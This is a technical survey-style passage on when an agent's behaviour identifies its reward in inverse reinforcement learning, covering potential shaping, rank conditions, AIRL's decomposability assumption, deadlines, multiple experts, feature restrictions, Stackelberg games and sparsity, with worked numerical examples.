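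Even when actions only weakly influence the next state, the reward can be identified in theory, but with real data, small estimation errors can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose the two actions in the two-state world lead to s1 with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495. The rank is still 1, but the log-odds under reward A fall to 0.009, and an error of 0.01 in estimating them shifts the inferred reward difference by 1.1. Cao and colleagues warn that all their uniqueness results are sensitive in this way when the equations are close to having spurious solutions.

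### Does any state-only reward fit?

The first two steps of the calculation can fail because the equations contradict each other. Cao and colleagues proved that a policy has a state-only explanation exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

λ(log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s)) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a0])

for every state s and action a, where a0 is the reference action. There are usually far more equations than unknowns. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent log-odds, and state-only rewards can produce at most a nine-dimensional family of them.

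A policy can therefore refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state world, a state-only reward gives "go to s1" the same log-odds in both states, so an agent that goes to s1 with probability 0.711 from s1 but 0.5 from s2 can't have a state-only reward. Equal log-odds don't prove that the reward is state-only, because an agent with reward B also produces them.

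Because of sampling error, estimated log-odds never satisfy the equations exactly, even when the assumption is true. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small. For the agent just described, the log-odds are 0.9 and 0, and the least-squares solution is v(s1) − v(s2) = 0.5, which gives log-odds of 0.45 in both states. To reproduce the policy exactly, we must add to the reward an extra 0.45 for choosing s1 over s2 in s1, and −0.45 in s2. If these corrections are much larger than sampling error could produce, the reward probably depends on the action.

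### Linked states and adversarial IRL

Machine-learning researchers know state-only identification mainly through adversarial IRL (AIRL), an algorithm for large problems with unknown transition probabilities (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). It trains a policy together with a classifier that distinguishes the policy's transitions from the demonstrator's. The classifier gives each transition the score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). Training adjusts the policy until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. Ideally, g is then the reward and h the value function, each up to a constant.

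At that point, the score equals log π(a|s) for a demonstrator with temperature 1. Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the score then contains no information beyond what is already in the policy. Anything more that AIRL learns about the reward comes from the assumptions used to split the score into g and h.

Fu and colleagues base the split on a property of the environment called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The environment is decomposable if every pair of states is linked. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 assumes that the environment is decomposable, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that IRL has returned a state-only reward that produces the same policy. It concludes that the two rewards also produce the same policy under any other transition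 probabilities, because they differ only by a constant. (A companion theorem, on transfer, argues that only state-only rewards can have this robustness.)

In a deterministic environment, decomposability and the rank condition are equivalent. Each action leads to a single state, so each row of the matrix has a 1 for one successor, a −1 for another and zeros elsewhere, or only zeros if both actions lead to the same state. We can draw a graph of the states with an edge between any two that share a predecessor. The matrix sends Φ to zero exactly when Φ is constant on each connected piece of this graph, so the rank is |S| minus the number of pieces. It equals |S| − 1 exactly when the graph is connected, that is, when all states are linked. Each additional piece leaves one more constant undetermined. A state that the agent can never enter forms a piece by itself, since no choice affects whether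 the agent collects its reward.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same condition in their corrected proof of Fu and colleagues' theorem, which explicitly assumes deterministic transitions and γ > 0. If two state-only rewards r and r' produce the same policy, then r'(s) − r(s) + f(s) = γf(s') for some function f and every possible transition from s to s'. The left-hand side depends only on s, so f has the same value at every successor of s. Following the links between states extends this equality to the whole environment, so f is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

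Gleave and Toyer's example of a failure is a grid coloured like a checkerboard, on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell. All successors of a white cell are black and vice versa, so the graph has two pieces. At γ = 0.9, lowering every white cell's reward by 1 and raising every black cell's by 0.9 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the discounted changes add up to −1 from any white cell and 0 from any black cell, whatever route the agent takes. A "stay" action would link the two colours, as would walls that leave the agent in place when it bumps into them, which many gridworlds have. Gleave and Toyer couldn't determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games or the simulated robots of MuJoCo, are decomposable.

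### Why linking is not enough when outcomes are random

Fu and colleagues didn't restrict their theorem to deterministic environments, but their proof has a step that requires it. They correctly showed that γE[f(s')] − f(s) must not depend on the action, but then concluded that f must be equal at all successors of s. When outcomes are random, only the expected value of f(s') has to be the same for every action.

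A world can be decomposable without its reward being identified. In one example with three states, a safe action always leads to s2, and a gamble leads to s1 or s3 with equal probability. All three states are linked, so the world is decomposable. But every row of the matrix is a multiple of (½, −1, ½), so the rank is 1, and identification requires 2. The agent's choices reveal only how r(s2) compares with the average of r(s1) and r(s3). At γ = 0.9, agents with rewards (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, −5) both take the safe action with probability 0.711, although the second strongly prefers s1 to s3. A third action that always leads to s1 would distinguish them.

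Decomposability is still necessary in random environments. If the states form two unlinked groups, a Φ that is 1 on one group and 0 on the other has the same expected next value under every action. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is also sufficient if the agent has enough control, meaning that in each state the number of actions with linearly independent effects equals the number of possible next states. The learner can then combine the equations for different actions into the ones it would have in a deterministic environment. Identification does not always need this much control, so the rank itself is the better test.

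The rank condition also helps explain an experiment by Fu and colleagues that their theorem doesn't properly cover. They generated random environments with 16 states and four actions, and gave the demonstrator a reward of 1 for acting in one state. AIRL recovered this reward when g could depend only on the state, and a shaped version of it when g could also depend on the action. The matrix for such an environment has 48 rows and must have rank 15 to meet the condition. Randomly drawn transition probabilities almost always give it that rank.

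AIRL has two further difficulties, both separate from identifiability. Its score depends on the next state, while log π(a|s) doesn't, so the two may be impossible to match exactly when transitions are random. Kang notes that replacing h(s') with its expected value fixes this mismatch but can't fix a rank deficiency. Gleave and Toyer add that training isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum that the theorem assumes.

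### When part of the state evolves regardless of the agent

Many environments have a part that changes by itself, such as the weather, market prices or the time of day. Suppose the state is a pair (x, e), where the agent influences x and the next e depends only on the current e. If Φ depends only on e, its expected next value is the same under every action, so the matrix sends every function of e to zero. If e has k possible values, the rank is at most |S| − k, so the condition fails whenever k is at least 2. Adding any function of e to the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

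For example, suppose the two-state world also has weather, sunny or rainy, which stays the same at each step with probability 0.7. There are now four states, so identification requires a rank of 3. The agent's actions have the same effects wherever it is, so there are only two distinct rows and the rank is 2. The agent's choices reveal how much it prefers s1 to s2 in each kind of weather, but not whether it prefers sun to rain. Each state can follow any of the others in one step, so all four are linked and a check for decomposability would miss the problem.

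If the weather at each step is an independent coin toss, the rank falls to 1. The agent then chooses its position without being able to predict the weather, so its choices reveal only its preference for s1 averaged over the two kinds of weather.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather, because a preference for sun can't affect its decisions. The preference would matter if the agent could move somewhere sunnier. The same problem is less obvious on the checkerboard, where the colour of the agent's cell alternates at every step whatever the agent does.

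### Rewards that stay the same over time

So far the agent has had no deadline. An agent with a deadline changes its behaviour as the deadline approaches, and these changes can reveal its reward even if the reward depends on the action. This relies on time-homogeneity, the assumption that the reward function is the same at every step. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward could change from step to step, the learner could again choose the value of every state freely at every step before the end. With a time-homogeneous reward, a single function has to fit the agent's policy at every distance from the deadline.

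Suppose the agent in the two-state world stops after a fixed number of steps and receives nothing afterwards. At the last step it has no future to consider, so its choice reveals the immediate reward alone. The rewards A, B and C, which no infinite record could separate at γ = 0.9, now differ clearly:

| Reward | Chance of "go to s1" before the last step | Chance of "go to s1" at the last step |
|---|---|---|
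| A: 1 for each step in s1 | 0.711 | 0.500 |
| B: 0.9 for each move to s1 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| C: 3 for each step in s1, −1.8 for each move there | 0.711 | 0.142 |

Two steps are enough to identify all four state-action rewards up to a constant. The last step gives the difference in reward between the two actions in each state, and the step before it gives the difference in value between the states.

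Only the final step distinguishes rewards A, B and C, so the learner has to know what happens after it. If the agent also receives a bonus of 1 for ending in s1, reward A produces 0.711 at every step, as reward B does without the bonus. The agent also has to know when the final step will come.

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting point, an MCE agent with temperature 1 follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. The learner can therefore infer the total for every path, up to a constant. To split these totals into rewards for single steps, the learner needs paths that visit the states in sufficiently different proportions. Kim and colleagues proved that if the agent in such an environment can get from any state-action pair to any other, a long enough horizon provides these paths exactly when the lengths of the environment's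 cycles have no common factor above 1.

Common factors in the cycle lengths matter because they fix how often the agent visits certain groups of states. If every cycle has an even length, for example, the states fall into two groups that the agent visits alternately. All paths of the same length from a given start then visit the first group equally often, and likewise the second. Adding a constant to the rewards in one group therefore raises the total for each of these paths by the same amount, which the learner can't detect. A single state in which the agent can stay removes the problem, because staying is a cycle of length 1. An algorithm can check the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of transitions between state-action pairs.

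Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. Their Theorem 3 shows that identification requires some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Theorem 4 turns identification into another rank calculation. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a sequence of actions and lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The row gives one linear equation for the unknown values of the states at the last decision. If the condition from Theorem 3 holds at the horizon in question, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank |S|.

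Cao and colleagues illustrate this with three states, here called X, Y and Z. The agent can go from X to Y or Z, but Y leads only to X, and Z leads only to Y. The cycles through X have lengths 2 and 3, which have no common factor. Cao and colleagues' general bound on the horizon is the product of the two lengths plus the number of moves needed to reach the farthest state, which is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 here. Without discounting, five steps are enough, because the paths XYXYX, XYXZY and XZYXZ visit the three states (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) times, and these rows are linearly independent. With four steps the rank is only 2.

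In the same world, the behaviour of an agent without a deadline does not identify even a state-only reward. Y and Z are linked, because both can follow X, but X is linked to neither. The agent's only real choice is between Y and Z, and it always chooses with the same odds. The learner gets one number from these odds but needs two to determine three rewards up to a constant. With a deadline, the odds vary with the time remaining, which gives the learner the second number.

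Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze build the maze so that the mouse can stay put somewhere. This is easy to do, but the theorem behind it assumes that the mouse plans for a trial of known length. If the mouse doesn't know when the trial will end, its last few choices look like all the others, and the learner is back to the infinite-horizon case. The learner also needs records of many short trials, since one long trial contains only one ending.

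### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can rebuild the maze has another option. Amin and Singh return to optimal agents with state-only rewards, but let the learner watch the same agent in several environments of its choosing. (Rolland and colleagues later studied identification from several experts.)

Amin and Singh start from the fact that two state-only rewards produce the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so no experiment can distinguish such rewards. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. The learner can therefore rescale any non-constant reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. Since a constant reward fits any behaviour, Amin and Singh don't require the learner to recognise an agent that has one.

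Experiments can determine everything else about the reward. Amin and Singh show that a logarithmic number of environments is enough if the learner can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions. To see how so few can suffice, suppose the learner already knows the best and worst states and designs an environment in which the agent can never leave either one. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. An optimal agent stays in s if r(s) is above p and gambles if it is below.

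Each such environment halves the range of possible values for r(s), and the learner can set a different p in every state, so it measures every state's reward at once. After seven environments, it has narrowed each reward to an interval shorter than 0.01. The measurement never becomes exact, but Amin and Singh also define an approximate form of identification, which allows a small error in each state's rescaled reward.

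Experimenters can rarely choose arbitrary transition probabilities. For a fixed list of available environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the environment that appears most informative about the reward. They prove that it matches the best possible selection up to logarithmic factors, and test it on a task inspired by behavioural psychology. The list still limits what can be learned. If the agent can't influence the weather in any of the environments, no selection will reveal whether it likes rain.

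## Does describing the reward by known features identify it?

An engineer who will never find out whether the agent likes rain can leave rain out of the reward. Many practical IRL systems restrict the reward in this way. The designer lists d features, each a number that the learner can calculate from the state and the action, such as the distance to a charging station. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features,

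r(s,a) = w·f(s,a) = w1f1(s,a) + … + wdfd(s,a),

and only has to infer the weights w.

How restrictive this assumption is depends on the list of features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere, the weighted sums include every state-action reward, so the assumption rules none out. If each state has its own feature instead, the weighted sums are the rewards that depend only on the state. Shorter lists rule out more rewards but may omit something the agent cares about. A designer who doesn't know the features can assume only that there are few of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this low-rank assumption alongside sparsity.

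### Features that cancel out

Weighted sums of features form a linear candidate set. By the test on differences, MCE behaviour therefore identifies the weights exactly when every choice of weights other than all zeros gives a reward outside the shaping subspace.

In the two-state world, let the feature "in s1" be 1 whenever the agent acts in s1, and let "moving to s1" be 1 whenever it chooses to go to or stay in s1. If only one of these features is on the list, behaviour identifies its weight, but if both are, behaviour identifies only 0.9w1 + w2, where w1 is the weight of "in s1" and w2 is the weight of "moving to s1". This is the same ambiguity as between rewards A and B, because "in s1" minus 0.9 times "moving to s1" is pure shaping.

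| Features on the list | Weights that fit the observed behaviour at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| In s1 | 1 |
| Moving to s1 | 0.9 |
| In s1, moving to s1 | Any with 0.9w1 + w2 = 0.9 |
| In s1, in s2 | Any with w1 − w2 = 1 |
| In s1, staying in s1 | 1 and 0 |

If the agent has reward A, the list with only "in s1" and the list that adds "moving to s1" are both correct, but behaviour identifies the reward only with the shorter list. So a designer can't safely add every feature that might matter. The choice of features also matters, because behaviour identifies both weights when the two features are "in s1" and "staying in s1". The agent can earn the reward for staying only when it is already in s1, so the difference between its log-odds in s1 and in s2 identifies that weight.

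This collision between "in s1" and "moving to s1" remains when outcomes are random. If each action fails one time in ten, the only change is that the 0.9 becomes 0.72.

A natural list of features can have the same problem. Suppose a designer describes a delivery robot by its distance from the depot and its progress, the expected reduction in that distance during the current step. At γ = 0.9, 0.9 times the progress plus 0.1 times the distance is pure shaping. A robot that loses 0.1 reward per step for each metre of distance therefore behaves exactly like one that gains 0.9 reward for each metre of progress.

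A collision can leave some weights identifiable. Any two sets of weights that fit the behaviour differ by a collision, so behaviour identifies a feature's weight if that feature has zero weight in every collision. For example, if the designer of the two-state world lists "in s1", "moving to s1" and "staying in s1", the only collision is between "in s1" and "moving to s1", so the learner can still determine how much the agent values staying in s1.

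### Two uses of the word "features"

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is easier to identify when the set of features is smaller. Cao and colleagues remark that features help with fitting a model but don't significantly change the problem. These claims are about different things, so they don't contradict each other.

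Cao and colleagues consider a learner that replaces the state with features. Suppose it replaces a robot's state with the robot's distance from the charger, which has 19 possible values. The reward can still be any function of the distance and the action, and the value function can still be any function of the distance. Their formula for the rewards consistent with a policy therefore still applies, now with 19 states, and behaviour leaves 19 numbers undetermined, one value for each distance.

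Rolland and colleagues keep the original states and restrict only the reward. If the reward must be a multiple of the distance, only one weight is unknown, and behaviour identifies it unless the agent's choices don't affect its expected total discounted distance.

But restricting the reward to a few features doesn't help much if shaping turns weighted sums of those features into other weighted sums of them. This happens in Cao and colleagues' linear-quadratic example, where the state s and the action a are real numbers and the next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise. The reward is a weighted sum of six features: s², sa, a², s, a and the constant 1. A maximum causal entropy agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean k1s + k2 and the same variance in every state. Its policy consists of three numbers, k1, k2 and the variance, which can't determine six weights.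 The three coefficients of a quadratic value function remain undetermined, though one of them only adds a constant to the reward.

For instance, suppose the next state is s + a plus noise of fixed size, and γ = 0.9. Shaping with the potential s² adds 0.9(s + a)² − s² = −0.1s² + 1.8sa + 0.9a², apart from a constant. This is also a weighted sum of the six features. Adding half of it to the reward −s² − a² gives −1.05s² + 0.9sa − 0.55a², which produces the same behaviour. The penalty on a² has almost halved, so the learner can't use this weight to measure how much the agent dislikes effort.

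Dropping the three features that involve the action leaves a quadratic reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that if such a reward fits the policy, it is unique up to a constant, but that it fits only for one value of k1, which is −1 in this example. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on its actions will, on average, move the whole distance to its favourite state in one step. If it covers only half the distance at each step, no state-only quadratic reward can explain its behaviour.

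### Several agents with the same reward

A designer who needs all six quadratic features can instead observe two agents with the same reward but different discount factors. Cao and colleagues proved that the agents' behaviour determines the quadratic reward up to a constant. They also gave a more general condition on the two environments for finite worlds, but it was hard to check. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a rank calculation.

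Each agent's policy determines the reward once we know that agent's value function. Since both agents have the same reward, the two resulting expressions must be equal for every state and action:

λ log π1(a|s) + v1(s) − γ1E1[v1(s')] = λ log π2(a|s) + v2(s) − γ2E2[v2(s')].

These are |S| × |A| linear equations for the 2|S| unknown values in v1 and v2. Their matrix has one block of rows for each action a,

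[ I − γ1P1,a   −(I − γ2P2,a) ],

where P1,a and P2,a contain the two agents' transition probabilities for that action. Rolland and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Full rank is impossible because a constant always remains open.

Geometrically, each agent's behaviour determines the reward only up to changes in that agent's shaping subspace, so the two together leave undetermined only the changes that lie in both subspaces. This overlap always includes the constants, and the rank is 2|S| minus its dimension. A third agent adds |S| unknown values and another set of equations, which raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1 (Corollary 4).

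If the two agents live in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. Two changes of value function cancel in the equations only if v1(s) − v2(s) equals the expected next value of γ1v1 − γ2v2 under every action, so that expected value can't depend on the action. The same property determined whether behaviour identifies a state-only reward, and Corollary 5 gives the same rank condition. A second discount factor therefore lets the learner drop the state-only assumption, but only in environments where that assumption would have been enough to identify the reward, which excludes the checkerboard.

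Rolland and colleagues tested these conditions on exact policies. They generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and in all 100 trials the matrix had the required rank of 35. They also used a 10 × 10 grid in which the reward depended on the cell and on the direction of movement, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down and 10 for left. Two agents with γ = 0.9 were enough to recover the reward up to a constant when one had a 40% chance of a random move and the other a 20% chance. Two agents with the same randomness but different discount factors were also enough.

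When the transition probabilities are estimated, the rank alone is misleading, because small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have sufficient rank. Theorem 8 therefore adds a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from these estimates must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. This singular value measures how close the equations are to having a solution other than the constants. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

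The printed algorithm for unrestricted rewards also has two errors that an implementation needs to correct. It inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the reward is identified only up to a constant, so the code needs a pseudo-inverse. It also reverses the signs of the value terms in the final formula for the reward.

### Variables that evolve on their own

Observing any number of agents can't identify an unrestricted reward if part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather in the earlier example. Rolland and colleagues prove this in Corollary 6, which holds even if the weather follows different probabilities for each agent.

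Rolland and colleagues use a windy grid with 100 cells and four wind directions, where the wind pushes the agent one extra step. Observing more agents, each under a different wind distribution, left less of the reward undetermined up to the fourth agent, but further agents made no difference. Rolland and colleagues suspect that this limit of four is connected to the number of wind directions.

Features can avoid the obstacle in Corollary 6. As before, the state is (x, e), where e evolves on its own. The changes to the reward that no agent's behaviour can reveal are functions of e alone, so a list of features avoids the obstacle only if no weighted sum of them is a non-constant function of e.

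If the available environments are varied enough, this condition is also sufficient. An agent with γ = 0 reveals every difference in reward between actions, so any remaining ambiguity can depend only on the state. If e never changes and the agent makes a single choice that fixes x forever, that choice reveals any difference in reward between two values of x, so the remaining ambiguity can depend only on e.

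The two-state world with weather shows how to apply the condition:

- "In s1" and "in s1 while it is sunny" are safe. No weighted sum of them depends only on the weather.
- Adding "sunny" leaves the weight of "sunny" open, but behaviour still identifies the other two weights.
- "In s1 while it is sunny" and "in s2 while it is sunny" look harmless, but they add up to "sunny". Behaviour reveals only the difference between their weights.

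For two agents, Theorem 7 adds one column to the matrix for each of the d features, and equations that require the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The weights are exactly identified when the rank is 2|S| + d. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the highest possible rank is one lower, and at that rank the reward is identified up to a constant. The only changes to the reward that remain possible are those that lie in both agents' shaping subspaces and are also weighted sums of the features. Adding an agent or restriction can shrink this overlap but not enlarge it.

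### A firm that invests

Rolland and colleagues applied Theorem 7 to a model of corporate investment by Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited. A firm's state consists of its capital k and its productivity z, with 20 levels of each. The firm chooses an investment rate a, and its capital becomes (1 − δ)k + ak, where δ is the depreciation rate. Productivity changes independently of the firm's capital and investment.

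The two environments in the comparison differed only in the volatility of productivity. Without features, the matrix had rank 552, below the required 799. The two policies therefore left 248 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, counting the constant. Corollary 6 accounts for at most 20 of these, since a function of productivity has only 20 values. The rest are undetermined because the two environments are so similar.

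Rolland and colleagues then restricted the reward to three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, (1 − δ)k, and its investment, ak. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, and the algorithm recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. No weighted sum of these features depends only on productivity, so Corollary 6 does not apply to them.

But this success probably depends on how they discretised the model. Having capital and acquiring capital are related in the same way as "in s1" and "moving to s1". Shaping with a potential equal to the firm's capital adds

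γ((1 − δ)k + ak) − k,

which is a weighted sum of the second and third features. Volatility doesn't appear in it, so neither version of the environment can reveal this change. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, for instance, the weights (1, 1, −1) produce the same behaviour as (1, 0.765, 0). In the first case, investment is costly. In the second it is free, but capital is worth less.

If capital followed the model's equation exactly, the rank could be at most 802. The reported rank is 803, presumably because the simulation rounds capital to one of 20 levels or caps it at the highest. An economist with data from real firms shouldn't count on such an effect to reveal the cost of investment. Data from firms with different discount rates would be more informative, because the weights in the collision differ for each γ.

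### Features and deadlines

A second agent can be unnecessary when the horizon is finite. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) study this case for a single MCE agent whose reward stays the same over time. They treat the reward and the agent's values at every step as unknowns in one large linear system. Solving it gives all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, in time that grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas the number of action sequences in Cao and colleagues' test grows exponentially. To describe the reward by known features, Shehab and colleagues keep only the solutions whose reward is a weighted sum of those features.

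Their test environment is a 5 × 5 grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it where it is. With a horizon of 15 steps, behaviour identifies an unrestricted reward up to a constant. It no longer does so if the agent can never stay in the same cell, as we would expect from Kim and colleagues' result about cycle lengths.

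Shehab and colleagues then add a wall beside the left column, so that an agent starting in the bottom-left corner can only travel upwards until it has passed the wall. The rewards of the cells beside the wall are then only partly identified. The agent has to pass through those cells anyway, so its behaviour gives little evidence of their rewards.

Describing the reward by two known features can be enough to identify it from behaviour. Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the agent's distances from a burger joint and a charging station, and try four placements of these landmarks. In three of them, behaviour identifies the weights on both distances exactly. In the fourth, their calculation leaves a constant undetermined, although they state that the reward is exactly recoverable in all four.

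If the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid, the two distances add up to 8 in every cell, so the agent's behaviour reveals only the difference between their weights. An agent that likes both landmarks equally has no reason to go anywhere, however much it likes them. No other placement makes a weighted sum of the distances constant and nonzero, so an experimenter can avoid this problem by moving one landmark out of its corner.

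### Rewards in strategic games

A learner can sometimes find out what another agent wants by changing its own behaviour instead of moving landmarks. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. For example, a ranger chooses how often to patrol each area, and a poacher reacts to the patrols. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of both players' actions, and its choices are noisy in the same way as an MCE agent's.

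The game has no states and no future rewards, so potential shaping can only add a constant to the reward. But the follower responds to the leader's average behaviour, which hides part of the follower's reward. For a fixed leader policy, the log-odds of the follower's |B| actions relative to a reference action give |B| − 1 linear equations in the reward weights. The learner can't identify the d weights from these equations if d is greater than |B| − 1. Even when there are enough equations, some may be redundant.

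Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can make the learnt reward useless to the leader, however much data it has. In a simple case, both players choose between two options, and the follower wants either to match the leader's choice or to avoid it. If the leader chooses each option half the time, both kinds of follower choose at random, so no number of observations can distinguish them.

The difference matters when the leader wants the follower to choose a particular option, say the first. The leader should always choose the first option itself if the follower likes to match, and always the second if the follower likes to avoid matching. If matching is worth 0.5 more to the follower than not matching, and the follower's temperature is 1, the right policy succeeds with probability 0.622. The wrong one succeeds with probability 0.378, which is worse than choosing at random. Bergerault and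 colleagues construct a similar pair of followers for every fixed policy the leader might use.

The leader can solve this problem by varying its policy, which has the same effect as watching an agent in several environments. The algorithm estimates the weights after each response, then chooses the leader policy expected to give the most information about them. The leader's expected loss from relying on the learnt reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, up to logarithmic factors, and provably no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The guarantee requires an initial exploration phase, whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the follower's weights relative to its temperature.

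Another test of the algorithm used a simulated anti-poaching game, with 50 runs for each setting. The algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives, which included a leader that kept to one randomly chosen policy and learners that observed a ranger and a poacher already playing an equilibrium of the game.

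## Do sparsity and simplicity single out the true reward?

A designer who can't list the features an agent cares about may still believe that there are few of them, or that the agent's reward is zero almost everywhere. IRL can use such a belief as an assumption that the agent's true reward is simple, or as a rule for choosing the simplest reward that fits the behaviour. The rule returns the true reward only if the assumption is true and no other equally simple reward produces the same behaviour.

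### Counting nonzero entries

A state-action reward is k-sparse if at most k of its |S| × |A| entries are nonzero. Two k-sparse rewards differ in at most 2k entries. The test on differences then implies that an MCE agent's behaviour identifies every k-sparse reward if and only if each nonzero element of the shaping subspace has more than 2k nonzero entries.

The converse also holds. If some nonzero shaping element h has at most 2k nonzero entries, they can be split into two groups of at most k each. Let the nonzero entries of one reward be the first group, and those of another be the second group with signs reversed. Both rewards are k-sparse and their difference is h, so they produce the same policy.

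In the two-state world, a potential Φ adds −0.1Φ(s1) for staying in s1, 0.9Φ(s2) − Φ(s1) for moving from s1 to s2, 0.9Φ(s1) − Φ(s2) for moving from s2 to s1, and −0.1Φ(s2) for staying in s2. If Φ is zero in exactly one state, exactly three of these entries are nonzero. If Φ is nonzero in both states, both staying entries are nonzero and so is at least one moving entry. Every nonzero shaping element therefore has at least three nonzero entries, so behaviour identifies rewards with one nonzero entry but not rewards with two.

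For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.9 for moving from s2 to s1 produces the same behaviour as rewards of 0.1 for staying in s1 and 1 for leaving it. Either way, the agent chooses s1 with probability 0.398 from s1 and 0.620 from s2. If the second reward is the true one, a learner that returns the sparsest fit will return the first, which has one nonzero entry instead of two, even though the true reward is also sparse. At γ = 0.5, the learner will predict a probability of 0.658 for moving from s2 to s1, when the correct value is 0.573.

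Rewards A and B are also both two-sparse, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them. Six two-sparse rewards explain the behaviour that A and B share, one for each pair of positions where the nonzero entries might be. This is because the policy gives us two independent numbers, which are just enough to determine two entries once we fix their positions.

| Reward | Stay in s1 | s1 to s2 | s2 to s1 | Stay in s2 | Sum of absolute values | Chance of "go to s1", γ = 0.5 |
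|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.622 |
| A − 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.622 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.711 |
| B − 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.8 | 0.711 |
| D | 0.474 | 0 | 0 | −0.474 | 0.947 | 0.671 |
| E | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0.989 |

No one-entry reward fits this behaviour, so "return the sparsest reward" ends in a six-way tie between rewards with four different forecasts.

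A larger environment doesn't necessarily let behaviour identify less sparse rewards. At the state where a nonzero Φ is largest in absolute value, the discounted next potential is too small to cancel it, so all |A| entries of the shaping element for that state are nonzero. Behaviour therefore always identifies k-sparse rewards when 2k is less than |A|. We can choose a nonzero Φ that makes any |S| − 1 entries zero, because this means solving |S| − 1 equations in |S| unknowns. Some shaping element therefore has at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 nonzero entries, so behaviour can't identify every k-sparse reward if k exceeds half of |S|(|A| − 1).

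When each state has few neighbours, the limit can be far below that ceiling. For example, a grid might have four actions, with the agent staying in place when it bumps into a wall. A potential on one corner cell then changes six entries, four for that cell and two for moves into it. Behaviour therefore doesn't identify three-sparse rewards, even on a grid with a million cells.

A goal that sounds sparse may also have more nonzero entries than the limit allows. A reward of 1 for each step in the corner has four nonzero entries, one for each action. A reward of 0.9 for every choice that leads to the corner also has four, and the two rewards produce the same behaviour for the same reason as A and B. Sparsity helps much more when the reward also depends only on the state. If the rank condition for state-only rewards holds, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every state's reward.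 Behaviour then identifies the reward exactly, as long as fewer than half of the states have a nonzero reward.

### Rewards on a single transition

Skalse and Abate use an extreme form of sparsity to show that restricting the candidate rewards can avoid one of their negative results. They note that if every candidate rewards only a single transition, no two candidates differ by potential shaping for any discount factor. Their proof that a learnt reward can fail when the discount factor changes then no longer applies.

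Behaviour still doesn't always identify which transition is rewarded. Suppose each action in the two-state world fails one time in ten. For an agent in s2 that chooses "go to s1", a reward of 1 for arriving has an expected value of 0.9, and so does a reward of 9 for failing to arrive. This equality holds at every discount factor, so it doesn't affect Skalse and Abate's point, but the expected values differ if the failure rate changes.

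In some worlds, single-transition rewards that produce the same behaviour at one discount factor also produce different behaviour at another. Suppose an agent can stay in a state or leave it for good, and after leaving it has two actions that make no difference. One candidate reward gives 0.1 for each step the agent stays, and the other gives −1 when it leaves. At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 under the first candidate, which equals the size of the penalty for leaving under the second. The MCE agent stays with probability 0.547 under both candidates. At γ = 0.5, it stays with probability 0.534 under the first and 0.670 under the second.

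Shaping alone doesn't turn one of these candidates into the other, because it would also change the reward for returning after having left. But returning is impossible, so S'-redistribution can reset that reward to zero. Here too, the two changes work only in combination. This can't happen when every state has at least three actions, because every nonzero shaping element then has at least three nonzero entries.

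### Wide margins and small rewards

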